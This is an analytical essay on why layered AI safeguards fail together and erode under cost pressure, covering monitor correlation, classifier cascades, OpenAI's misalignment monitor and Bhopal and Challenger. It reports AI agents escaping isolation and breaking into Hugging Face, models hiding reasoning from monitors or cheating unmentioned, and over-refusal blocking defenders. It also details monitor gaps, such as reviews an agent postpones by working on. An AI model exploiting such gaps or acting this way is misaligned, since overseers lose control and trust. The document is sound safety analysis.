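Most of this evidence comes from exam questions and language tasks, and a test on actual monitors gave a less clear result. In the preprint *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) had 24 models from nine families look for backdoors planted in code. Monitors from the same family agreed slightly more than others (a difference of 0.064 in correlation), but this could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Pairing a monitor with an equally skilled one from another family didn't measurably improve detection. Skilled monitors agreed more than weak ones, largely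 because they found the same real backdoors, which is no cause for concern. These results don't show that family is irrelevant, since the estimate still points in the expected direction. The estimate is also sensitive to which monitors are included, as the family difference had been 0.104 and statistically significant with 22 monitors instead of 24.

### Where the dependence comes from

**Shared pretraining data** is the obvious explanation for agreement between models from unrelated companies. Developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, so their models can pick up the same misconceptions. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known link between them, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. But none of these studies isolates the effect of the data. Goel and colleagues looked for other reasons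 why models' errors become more similar as the models improve. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and a different architecture didn't seem to be enough to avoid it. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, so similar training methods may contribute as much as similar data.

**A shared base model** links safeguards more directly. Two Llama models gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. One of them was built by adding vision to a text model closely related to the other. A defect in the base model can also affect every safeguard built from it. Dung and Mai cite research that traces emergent misalignment to "evil" personas that a model learns in pretraining, before any alignment technique is applied.

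The extreme case is a model that monitors itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions, either in a fresh conversation or right after the model had produced the work. The models were more lenient when they had just produced the work. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed an attacker's hidden instructions. In another, a monitor's AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen good piece of work above a randomly chosen bad one, fell from 0.99 to 0.89, so it ranked 11% of such pairs wrongly instead of 1%.

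The effect depended on whether the code appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own output. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. Moving the work to a fresh conversation largely avoids this, but a developer might never notice the problem, because the same monitor still scored 0.99 when it rated another model's code in the lenient format. Khullar and colleagues point out that the result resembles collusion, although these models were very unlikely to be scheming.

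**AI feedback from a related model** can pass on errors during training. RLAIF is convenient because it works even when the grader and the model in training start out as the same model. But Kim and colleagues found that a grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Such a grader rewards the mistakes it shares with the model in training, and a monitor from the same family may then miss them too.

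Traits can also pass between models through text that looks harmless, which researchers call subliminal learning. Gisler, He and Qiu told a teacher model to love an animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text (*You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, 2026). Training on the paraphrases raised a student model's preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference spread even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. A reviewer reading the training data would have found nothing to remove, so data filtering would fail along with the feedback.

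It is unclear how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect disappears when researchers train all of the model's weights. It also depends on context. In one test, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9% to 50% when the student had the same standing instructions as in training, but only to 13% when it had none. The original 2025 study did find the effect in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

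Training and chain-of-thought monitoring can fail together, because training can change the reasoning text that the monitor reads. If a developer penalizes a model whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. If it learns to cheat without mentioning it, training has failed and has also removed the evidence the monitor needs. The monitor then reports less cheating than before, although the model still cheats.

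Safeguards that share no model can still fail together if they rely on **shared infrastructure**. Four of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms, for example, depend on the agent not gaining administrator rights. In a cascade, later safeguards also depend on earlier ones. OpenAI's reviewing model receives only a small random sample of the activity that the probes clear, so when the probes wrongly clear something, the whole cascade usually misses it.

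### Layers of different kinds

The natural reply is that a well-designed system also includes safeguards that aren't language models. A network rule doesn't process prompts, so a cleverly worded prompt doesn't affect it, and neither do the misconceptions a model picked up in pretraining. This is a good argument, and the limited data on it are encouraging.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic study by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), shows that a second layer of the same kind may add little protection. The study tested an older system with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers got past both with a single prompt that split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces of code and told the model to disguise its answer. A single classifier that read the prompt and the answer together did better. Testers found two serious weaknesses in it in 226,000 attempts,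 compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair, which is about half the rate. This comparison is rough because testers found so few weaknesses and the two systems protected different models.

Cunningham and colleagues then combined a classifier with an activation probe. On about 7,000 attempts to get around the safeguards, the probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated than the scores of two classifiers. The probe and a small classifier together also stopped more attacks than a more expensive pair of classifiers. So using different methods helped, even though both layers learned from the same kind of examples and the probe's training labels came from a classifier built on the same model whose activity the probe reads.

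A probe and a classifier are still much more alike than a trained disposition and a network barrier. None of these studies measures how often a barrier fails when training has failed, so the evidence comes from individual cases. In Anthropic's credentials exercise, a network rule would have stopped the leak every time training failed. But in the attack on Cowork, one malicious file got past both the model's training and the network filter.

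There is reason to expect some dependence even here. A well-behaved agent rarely tests the limits of its sandbox, but one looking for a way out may try many routes, and a more capable agent is more likely to find a gap. A barrier's record with well-behaved agents is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform when training fails. Monitors caught an OpenAI agent in September 2026 after its training and network isolation had both failed to stop it from reaching an outside chatbot.

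## What does each safeguard cost, and what is lost when it is made cheaper?

Monitors like the ones that caught the OpenAI agent in September 2026 need a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates their overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute they cover, meaning the computing power a model uses to produce output, whether for a customer or during reinforcement learning. Developers can reduce this overhead in several ways, most of which let some harmful activity through unexamined.

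The 20% applies only to the work OpenAI monitors, and it varies a lot between workloads. If monitors covered a quarter of the company's inference, they would add 5% to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the share it monitors and won't pass the cost on to customers. Monitoring also uses limited chips. Every 100 units of monitored work need another 20 for the monitors, so a fixed number of chips does about 17% less work than it could without them. The 20% already reflects the compute saved by running the monitors as a cascade.

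OpenAI says its work on sandboxes and network controls brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not put a number on that cost. It also acknowledges that its newer safety requirements slow down releases.

### How Anthropic's classifiers became cheaper

Anthropic has published more detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples for them from a "constitution", a written description of forbidden and permitted content. The first version, from early 2025, used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, or about one request in 260, which made it hard to use widely.

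Their 2026 study compares a rebuilt version of that pair with three newer designs:

| Design | Compute (older pair = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
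| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The single classifier needs more compute than the older pair because a larger model now reads the answers as well as the prompts. The third design puts a classifier about a third the size in front of the larger one. The small classifier passes on only roughly 10% of traffic, but it reads everything, so it accounts for 77% of the system's compute. This design needs 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier. A newer version of the larger classifier would have reduced compute threefold by itself, so adding the small classifier contributed a factor of only about 1.8.

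The last design saves far more because its probe reads internal activity that the protected model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3, a Google model, would need about 377,000 operations for each token, or piece of text, roughly 20,000 times fewer than the 8 billion or so that a small separate model would need. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. If the older pair still added 23% to computing costs, the new system would add less than 1%.

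Anthropic's classifiers therefore became much cheaper without any sign of becoming weaker. The evidence that they became stronger is thinner than the table suggests. Testers found one serious weakness in the last design in about 198,000 attempts. A standard 95% confidence interval for a single finding runs from about 0.1 to 28 per million attempts, which includes the older pair's rate of 18.7. The two-stage design without a probe also did well in the official tests, but experts outside the bounty program used automated tools and considerable effort to get past it on a whole range of questions.

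Evading classifiers can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that split up the request and disguise the answer. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%, but it scored only 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore receive worse instructions, although the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise would reduce accuracy less.

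### Harmless work that safeguards block

The new system refuses one request in 2,000, including some that are harmful. An average like this can hide a heavy burden on a small group. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a specialist whose legitimate work resembles what the classifier is meant to flag, and the classifier refuses 20% of those requests. They would add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, but the specialist would find the model close to useless for some jobs. In tests, when Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the separate classifiers to flag the same share of ordinary conversations, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Using the probe to save compute may therefore make the model less useful to scientists.

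*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes the same problem for people who defend computer networks. They analyze malicious programs and study working attacks, which can look much like preparing an attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help with the forensic work, and the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), delayed the company's response. Bianco points out that most organizations don't have the expertise to switch models during an emergency.

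Bianco also argues that refusals burden defenders more than attackers, since attackers can choose open-weight models with fewer restrictions while defenders depend on cloud services that refuse their requests. This is a serious objection to blocking cybersecurity requests from everyone, but it is weaker if the restricted models are much better than the open-weight ones, because refusing attackers then still prevents harm. Bianco thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap. He works for Cisco Talos, the threat research group of a company that sells security products. His one detailed case shows that a refusal can hurt defenders at a critical moment, but he gives no refusal rates to show how often this happens. He recommends that security teams record their own rates, which would help answer that question.

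A developer can reduce refusals by raising the score at which a classifier acts, but the classifier then misses more harmful requests. The developer can avoid this trade-off by vetting customers and giving defenders a less restricted model, but it must then check identities and trust that nobody steals a vetted account.

OpenAI observes that safeguards which block actions also limit what it can learn about how its models would behave without them. If a sandbox or classifier stops an agent at the first suspicious step, researchers can't tell whether the agent would have gone on to do damage or stopped on its own.

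### The monitorability tax

Some safeguards require a developer to run a different model than it would otherwise choose. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls one cost of this kind a monitorability tax. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict something about an agent's behavior, such as whether it cheated, from what the monitor can see. In almost every test, monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, so a model that writes out more of its reasoning is easier to supervise.

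OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to 100, and gave them all the same reinforcement learning on math, science and coding. It then ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, or how long the model reasons before answering. A small model that reasoned for longer could match the capability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and monitors could predict the small model's behavior better. A likely reason is that a larger model does more computation for every word it writes, so more of its reasoning can happen internally, where a monitor that reads text can't detect it.

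The small model needs more inference compute to reach the same level. The developer could instead use that compute to let the large model think longer, which would make it slightly more capable but harder to monitor. The tax is therefore partly the extra compute and partly the small loss of capability from not using that compute on the large model. Users may also have to wait longer, which OpenAI didn't account for. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of the middle-sized models didn't fit the trend well. OpenAI also measured capability on the same kinds of problems it had used for training, and a small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar ones.

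OpenAI also tested a cheaper option, asking the model follow-up questions after it finished, such as whether it did anything "sketchy". The developer pays for extra reasoning only in cases that deserve a closer look. In early results, this made the models easier to monitor, especially when they had thought only briefly the first time. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before it replied. The models revealed less in the replies themselves.

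Both methods depend on the written reasoning reflecting what the model is doing, and this has become less certain since 2025. That year, OpenAI examined two of its large training runs and found that reinforcement learning had not noticeably reduced monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a later statement in which the company says it takes "very seriously the decrease in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability", referring to the flagship model it released in September 2026. Diario TI reports that, according to OpenAI, advanced models including Astra have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. If a model can leave its intentions out of the text, making it think for longer costs as much as before but may give the monitor less useful information.

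### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade catches a harmful act only if every stage flags it. Suppose three stages catch 95%, 90% and 95% of the harmful acts that reach them. These rates are invented, like the others in this illustration. The cascade then catches 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 81%, of all harmful acts. Adding a fourth stage that catches 95% would lower this to about 77%.

If the same three checks each examine everything and any one of them can raise the alarm, a harmful act has to get past all three. If the checks are also independent, they miss 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.05 of harmful acts, or 1 in 4,000. The cascade misses nearly one in five, so a developer who counted its three stages as independent layers would underestimate the number of missed acts by a factor of about 750.

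The cascade's advantage lies in compute and false alarms. Say the first check is a probe that costs practically nothing but flags 10% of harmless actions. The second is a reviewing model that costs one unit of compute per action and flags 5% of harmless ones, and the third is an investigating agent that costs 20 units and flags 2%. For a million harmless actions, assuming the checks make their mistakes independently, the results are as follows:

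| Arrangement | Harmful acts missed | False alarms per million harmless actions | Compute (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three checks see everything, and any one can raise the alarm | 0.025% | 162,100 | 21 million |
| Cascade | 18.8% | 100 | 200,000 |
| Cascade, plus a random 5% of what the probe clears | 18.6% | 145 | 290,000 |
| Cascade without the probe | 14.5% | 1,000 | 2 million |

The first arrangement is unworkable because it raises a false alarm on one harmless action in six. A developer with plenty of compute could run all three checks on every action but raise an alarm only when at least two flag it. This would miss 1.2% of harmful acts and raise 7,800 false alarms. The cascade's high miss rate therefore comes from using 99% less compute as well as from avoiding false alarms.

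A cascade compares better with running every check on every act when the checks tend to miss the same acts, because the later stages would have missed most of the harmful acts that an earlier stage wrongly clears. Suppose three checks would catch 95%, 90% and 95% of harmful acts if each saw them all, and their misses overlap as much as possible. The cascade then catches 90%, the same as its weakest stage, while running all three checks on everything catches 95%, the same as the best single check. A developer whose monitors are three similar language models therefore loses fairly little by arranging them in a cascade. The loss is much greater if the checks really differ, because each stage then clears harmful acts that another could have caught.

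### Where OpenAI's monitor saves compute

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal monitoring system, a cascade of this kind with four stages that run from activation probes to a comparison with network logs. Diario TI notes that OpenAI has published no detection rates, so outsiders can't repeat the arithmetic with real numbers.

**Random sampling** limits the damage when the probes are wrong. According to Diario TI, OpenAI takes its 5% sample because it is still finding out whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior. In the illustration, the sample lowers the overall miss rate only from 18.8% to 18.6%. It matters more for a kind of misbehavior that the probe can't detect at all, because the later stages would catch about 4% of such acts (5% × 0.90 × 0.95) instead of none.

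If agents did the same thing 100 times, the monitor would have a 99% chance of catching it at least once, and OpenAI would know about the gap. If an agent did it only once, the monitor would miss it 96% of the time. Sampling therefore works well for repeated behavior, such as cheating on coding tests, but badly for a single theft of data. It also gives an estimate of how much the probes miss, which the rest of the cascade can't provide.

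**Skipping the probes** uses more compute but lets the reviewing model see everything. OpenAI does this for its frontier reinforcement learning runs and its employees' coding traffic. NDTV Profit gives the sensitivity of the probes as the reason. With the invented rates, skipping the probe takes ten times as much compute and produces ten times as many false alarms, while misses fall from 18.8% to 14.5%. That would not be worthwhile for routine traffic, but it could make sense where a single miss might have very serious consequences.

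False alarms use up people's attention, which a developer can't buy as easily as compute. If 10 in every million actions are harmful, the cascade without the probe produces about nine real alerts and 1,000 false ones per million actions. OpenAI seems to face a milder version of this problem. According to Diario TI, false alarms prevent it from alerting staff around the clock for all its work. Only alerts about frontier training can wake someone at night. OpenAI has switched off alerts for its employees' coding traffic, and alerts about most other work reach people only during office hours, so one raised on a Friday evening could go unread until Monday.

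**A smaller monitor** also saves compute. OpenAI found that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more than those built on two weaker models in the same family, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. Part of Sol's advantage came from monitoring instructions that OpenAI had tuned for it, but larger monitors also generally did better in OpenAI's 2025 tests. Reasoning monitors improved when they thought for longer, and the extra thinking helped more when they could read the agent's chain of thought.

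### Review after the act

OpenAI's reviewing model reads an agent's work after the agent has acted. NDTV Profit reports that, for frontier training and employees' coding traffic, it does this at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarizes its earlier work to make room for more text. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Reviewing each action before it is taken would slow agents down. If each review took five seconds, an agent taking 500 actions would wait about 42 minutes in total.

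Safety is another argument for late review during training. To avoid teaching a model to hide its misconduct, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags something and keeps the example in the training run. Blocking the action would often lower the reward, because an agent that can't complete its plan will often fail the task. This argument doesn't apply to a deployed model, because blocking its actions doesn't train it.

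Late review gives up prevention. The rules OpenAI described in August allow 30 minutes for an alert, then up to 30 more for staff to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the work. An agent could in principle continue for an hour after the system first flagged it. By October, some critical alerts could pause the work automatically.

The timing of a review can also create gaps. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI, tested the version of the monitor that OpenAI used until 21 July. According to Diario TI's summary of their findings, the monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone its review indefinitely by continuing to work. The monitor also didn't check the moments when agents summarized their earlier work, so about 10% of the coding traffic it was supposed to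 cover may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws the testers found and is still working on one.

Anthropic's classifiers, by contrast, can act before the harm is complete, because they read an answer in batches while the model is writing it and can cut it off partway through. Probes make this practical because they can check every token without noticeably more compute. The classifiers also have an easier job than OpenAI's monitor. Dangerous weapons instructions are harmful as text, so a classifier can judge them from the conversation, but a command that copies a file may be harmless or a theft depending on what the agent did an hour earlier and where the file goes next. Checking for theft before the command runs would require something closer to OpenAI's investigating agent, which needs much more compute and time.

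### Monitoring only the riskiest work

Leaving some work unmonitored saves a developer all the overhead of monitoring it. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on its staff's use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest because they combined capable models with tools and access to sensitive systems. That was a reasonable way to spend a limited budget, but it did not cover the evaluations in which the attack on Hugging Face began. Selective monitoring works only if the developer can tell in advance which work is dangerous, and a surprising failure is likely to come from work that looked safe.

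OpenAI now monitors much more than it used to. For models at least as capable as Astra, it monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and environment where the model can use tools. It also monitors most work by other models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Diario TI.

The monitor has more gaps outside the company. OpenAI has adapted it for customers' use of tools with models above its critical threshold for cybersecurity. It covers requests with tools made through the Responses API but not through Chat Completions, another of OpenAI's programming interfaces. OpenAI has also promised some customers that it won't retain their data, which can limit how much of an agent's history is available to the monitor. Flagged cases don't routinely go to OpenAI's human reviewers. The monitor can pause a conversation and prompt the user to review it, which helps if the agent has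 gone wrong but not if the user is causing the harm. These gaps are due only partly to compute, and also to privacy and technical limits.

### What probes may not see

Probes provide the largest savings in both companies' systems, but they get all their information from the model they are supposed to check. If the model doesn't represent something as harmful, its internal activity may contain no sign of harm for a probe to detect. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a riddle about capturing "winter's breath" that actually describes how to make hydrochloric acid. A model that processed the riddle as poetry would give the probe little to detect, but it would also be unlikely to give useful instructions, because those require an understanding of the chemistry. This limitation may therefore matter less for dangerous knowledge than it first appears.

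On recorded attempts to get around the safeguards, a probe that read every layer of the model's network let roughly 1.4% of attacks succeed, almost as good a result as the small separate classifier's. The relatively low correlation between the two is also evidence against the idea that probes miss the same attacks as every other check. But Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe only with separate classifiers, so their results don't show how often it misses requests that the protected model, despite its training, also fails to refuse.

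Another way to save on a probe is to have it read fewer of the model's layers, but this made Cunningham and colleagues' probe perform worse. *AI safety at the frontier*, a roundup of research papers from January 2026, compares their cascade with a similar one from Google DeepMind, which uses a single middle layer, reads only the prompts and tries to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Known attacks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tried. The simpler probe isn't necessarily the cause, because cyberattacks are the more difficult subject, according to the roundup.

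Both of those systems deal with people who misuse a model, and neither addresses the possibility that reinforcement learning changes a model's internal activity so that a probe no longer recognizes its misbehavior. OpenAI's probes face this problem because they look for misbehavior by the model itself. If they stopped working during a training run, they would flag less misbehavior, just as they would if the model had improved. On traffic that goes through the probes, the random 5% sample could reveal the difference, provided the reviewing model can still recognize the misbehavior from the agent's reasoning and actions.

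## Why does cost pressure weaken safeguards over time?

Like probes, other safeguards can fail without anyone noticing, because the remaining layers usually still stop the harm. The money saved by neglecting a layer, however, shows up in the accounts at once. This is the main reason cost pressure leads to erosion, even when nobody has decided that safety matters less. Erosion is the gradual weakening, narrowing or removal of a safeguard while the system it protects keeps running.

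### What the loss of one layer looks like

Suppose a company's AI system has four independent layers of safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, and faces 100 dangerous events a year. (These figures are invented, like the others in this section's illustrations.) All four layers fail together once in 10,000 events, so the company should expect 0.01 accidents a year, or one a century. If it drops one layer, it should expect 0.1 a year, or one a decade. The risk has risen tenfold, but there is still a 90% chance of no accident in the first year and a 74% chance of none in the first three. The company would need about 30 years without an accident to rule out a rate as high as 0.1 a year with 95% confidence.

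Suppose the layer costs $1 million a year and an accident costs $20 million. Dropping the layer saves $1 million a year but adds 0.09 expected accidents, which cost $1.8 million on average. The expected net loss is $800,000 a year, but in about nine years out of ten no accident happens and only the saving is visible.

Layers can also weaken without anyone removing them. Suppose four teams each run one layer, and each lets its layer's failure rate rise from 10% to 20%, perhaps by raising the score at which a classifier acts or by giving a monitor less to read. Each team has only doubled its own layer's failure rate, but the chance that all four layers fail together is now 16 times as high. Even then, there is an 85% chance of no accident in the first year.

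### Drift toward the limit

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen tries to explain why companies so often end up close to an accident without meaning to. He pictures work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, the staff can't cope with the workload beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. People constantly try small changes to how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers push for efficiency and workers soon find easier methods, and both pressures move the work toward the safety boundary.

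The approval prompts in Claude Code are a small example of the second pressure, because users gave them less and less attention even though no manager had told them to hurry.

Layered defenses make it harder to see how close a system is to an accident. Rasmussen points out that breaching one of several defenses has no immediate visible effect, and that how close one person is to an accident depends on what people in other departments have done to the other defenses. He concludes that defense in depth is likely to degenerate systematically over time wherever pressure for cost-effectiveness dominates.

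Rasmussen's main example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. He traces the accident to separate decisions about the ship's design, the berths, passenger numbers, truck loads, the crew's working patterns and the timetable. Each decision-maker was trying to run their own part of the business economically, and none could see the whole operation. He thinks that if the crew had avoided the final mistake, something else would very likely have set off the accident later.

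Rasmussen's evidence comes from court reports on disasters at Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Flixborough, an English chemical plant that exploded in 1974. These cases can't show how many companies under the same pressure stay safe. Chernobyl also fits poorly with the "aggressive, competitive environment" he blames, because the Soviet state ran the plant, although a state can demand output too. The model has no units, so nobody can use it to calculate how fast an organization is drifting or how far it is from the boundary. The model does explain how a series of sensible local decisions can add up to a dangerous system.

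### Bhopal

The pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank that held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid. The water reacted with the liquid and heated it until it escaped as gas, which killed thousands of people in the surrounding neighborhoods.

The plant had several layers of protection against such a release. A refrigeration unit was supposed to keep the tank cold, which would have slowed the reaction, but managers had shut it down about six months earlier. A scrubber was supposed to neutralize escaping gas with caustic soda, but it was on standby. A flare tower was supposed to burn gas off, but workers had disconnected it to replace a corroded pipe. The water jets worked, but they couldn't reach the height where the gas was escaping.

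Cost explains some of these shutdowns better than others. The plant was selling much less pesticide than its owners had planned and losing money, and it had cut staff and maintenance. Cost is most convincing as an explanation for the refrigeration unit, which managers switched off while the tank still held methyl isocyanate. It explains less about the scrubber, which was on standby because the unit that made the chemical had stopped production. The flare tower is somewhere in between. Every plant has to take equipment out of service for repairs, but a plant with fewer maintenance workers does so for longer, and this one kept a large stock of the chemical while the flare was disconnected.

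Union Carbide maintains that a disgruntled employee deliberately put the water in the tank, but others dispute this. Sabotage wouldn't explain why the safeguards were out of service. A better objection to the simple account is that the scrubber and the flare may have been too small for a release of this size even if they had been working. If so, the plant had fewer effective layers than its designers believed, and shutting down the refrigeration mattered even more.

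Bhopal also shows that cost pressure can be a common cause of safeguard failures. The same managers ran the plant's refrigeration unit, scrubber and flare tower on the same shrinking budget, so their failures were less independent than their different working principles might suggest. An AI model's safeguards can also share a budget, even if one is a network rule and another is a classifier.

### How a warning becomes normal

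The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its seven astronauts, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. NASA had known for years that the seals were eroding in flight. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA kept flying the shuttle. She described a process she called normalization of deviance, in which people accept something that deviates from what they expected, nothing bad happens, and they accept it again, until they no longer see it as a deviation.

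A later chapter, *System Effects* (Vaughan), describes how the warnings came to seem less serious. Often a flight with damaged seals was followed by one with less damage or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Sometimes the damage was unusually bad, but it happened in circumstances so odd that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually erosion became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that engineers had used a heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, and the repair seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

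As a safeguard against this kind of mistake, NASA put the engineers' risk assessments through an open, deliberately adversarial review with four tiers before every launch. But the upper tiers relied on the evidence that the project groups sent them, which in effect made the review a cascade. When the groups concluded that the seals were safe to fly, each tier tended to confirm it.

Cost pressure led NASA to cut its safety staff while it was increasing the number of flights, and to hand more of the oversight to contractors. NASA also needed to keep to its schedule to secure its annual funding from Congress. Vaughan doesn't think managers knowingly traded safety for the schedule, though. NASA always stopped flying to fix problems it considered a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. The schedule affected how it handled ambiguous problems, which never got a thorough analysis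 because the shuttle seemed to be withstanding them.

Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, offers a different explanation in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. During the Apollo moon program, managers stopped analyzing risk because the estimated chance of a fatal accident was so high that they feared it would alarm the public. The shuttle's designers then accepted a high risk without knowing how high it was. On this account, NASA lost the crucial safeguard, risk analysis, through a single decision made years before anyone saw an eroded seal.

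The two explanations are compatible, because an organization without a risk estimate has to judge by its record, and a good record can be weak evidence of safety. Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If every flight had carried the same risk, 24 successes would show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk was below about 12% per flight.

In 2003 the shuttle Columbia was lost after a piece of foam hit it during launch. NASA had known about the foam for years, and the official investigators found the same pattern as in the Challenger case. This is good evidence that the pattern can recur, but it isn't a fully independent test of the theory, because both accidents happened at the same agency and the investigators had Vaughan on their staff and compared their findings with her earlier work.

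People who review alerts from AI monitors work in conditions that encourage the same habit. Most alerts are false alarms, so a reviewer who dismisses one is usually right.

### Relying on the other layers

Having several layers can itself make people less careful. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire for three reasons. An extra component can introduce a fault that disables all the others, as a guard who secretly works for the attackers might. People may do less because they count on somebody else to do the job, which Sagan calls social shirking. An organization that feels better protected may operate more dangerously, which he calls overcompensation.

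Another reason, given by the design researcher Don Norman in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), is that dedicated workers will find a way around a safety measure that interferes with their work. For example, a programmer trying to meet a deadline may approve every request from an agent.

Social shirking is more likely to reduce the protection a layer adds than to make the whole system worse than it was without the layer. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 10% of harmful acts. With two equally careful and independent reviewers, 1% would get past both. If each relaxes because the other is there and starts missing 20%, 4% would get past both. Much of the benefit is lost, but two reviewers are still clearly better than one. Each would have to miss about 32% before the second reviewer was useless.

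*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) reports a similar result from a computer simulation of a simple security system. Adding guards could make the system less secure, because some faults disabled everything at once. Shirking made the system less efficient and worsened the effect of those shared faults, while overcompensation didn't cause the system to backfire. A simulation only works out the consequences of its assumptions, so this one tests Sagan's logic rather than how real guards behave.

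There is little evidence from real sites. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, suggests other ways a larger guard force could backfire, such as guards feeling less like valued members of a team. He cites interviews with guards as some evidence that these effects occurred at American plants after 2001. But he also says that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit, and that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, goes further and considers redundancy in Sagan's sense of little relevance to nuclear security.

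Researchers in other fields have studied overcompensation more, usually under the name risk compensation. The forum essay *Notes on risk compensation* cites a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. It also cites studies of NASCAR racing, where the evidence for a large effect seems especially strong. But researchers who measure the effect of safety improvements usually find that some of the benefit remains.

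### Competition between developers

Competition gives AI developers a further reason to spend less on safeguards. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, where each team can go faster by skimping on precautions. More teams, and more hostility between them, can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. *Racing to the precipice* also found, surprisingly, that the danger grows when the teams know more about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that publicly revealing capabilities usually reduces the risk, except in very rivalrous races where skimping on precautions nearly guarantees a win.

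Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the safety tax into a model of this kind. Each developer buys computing power at a price r and divides it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ). Performance is

p = B × Xₚ^β

and safety is

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer's spending is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. The important variable is θ, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance increases. A high θ means a large safety tax. s is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of safety.

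A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. The winner receives a payoff of 1 if there is no disaster, and everyone loses d if there is one. Each developer chooses its spending to maximize its expected payoff, given what the others do.

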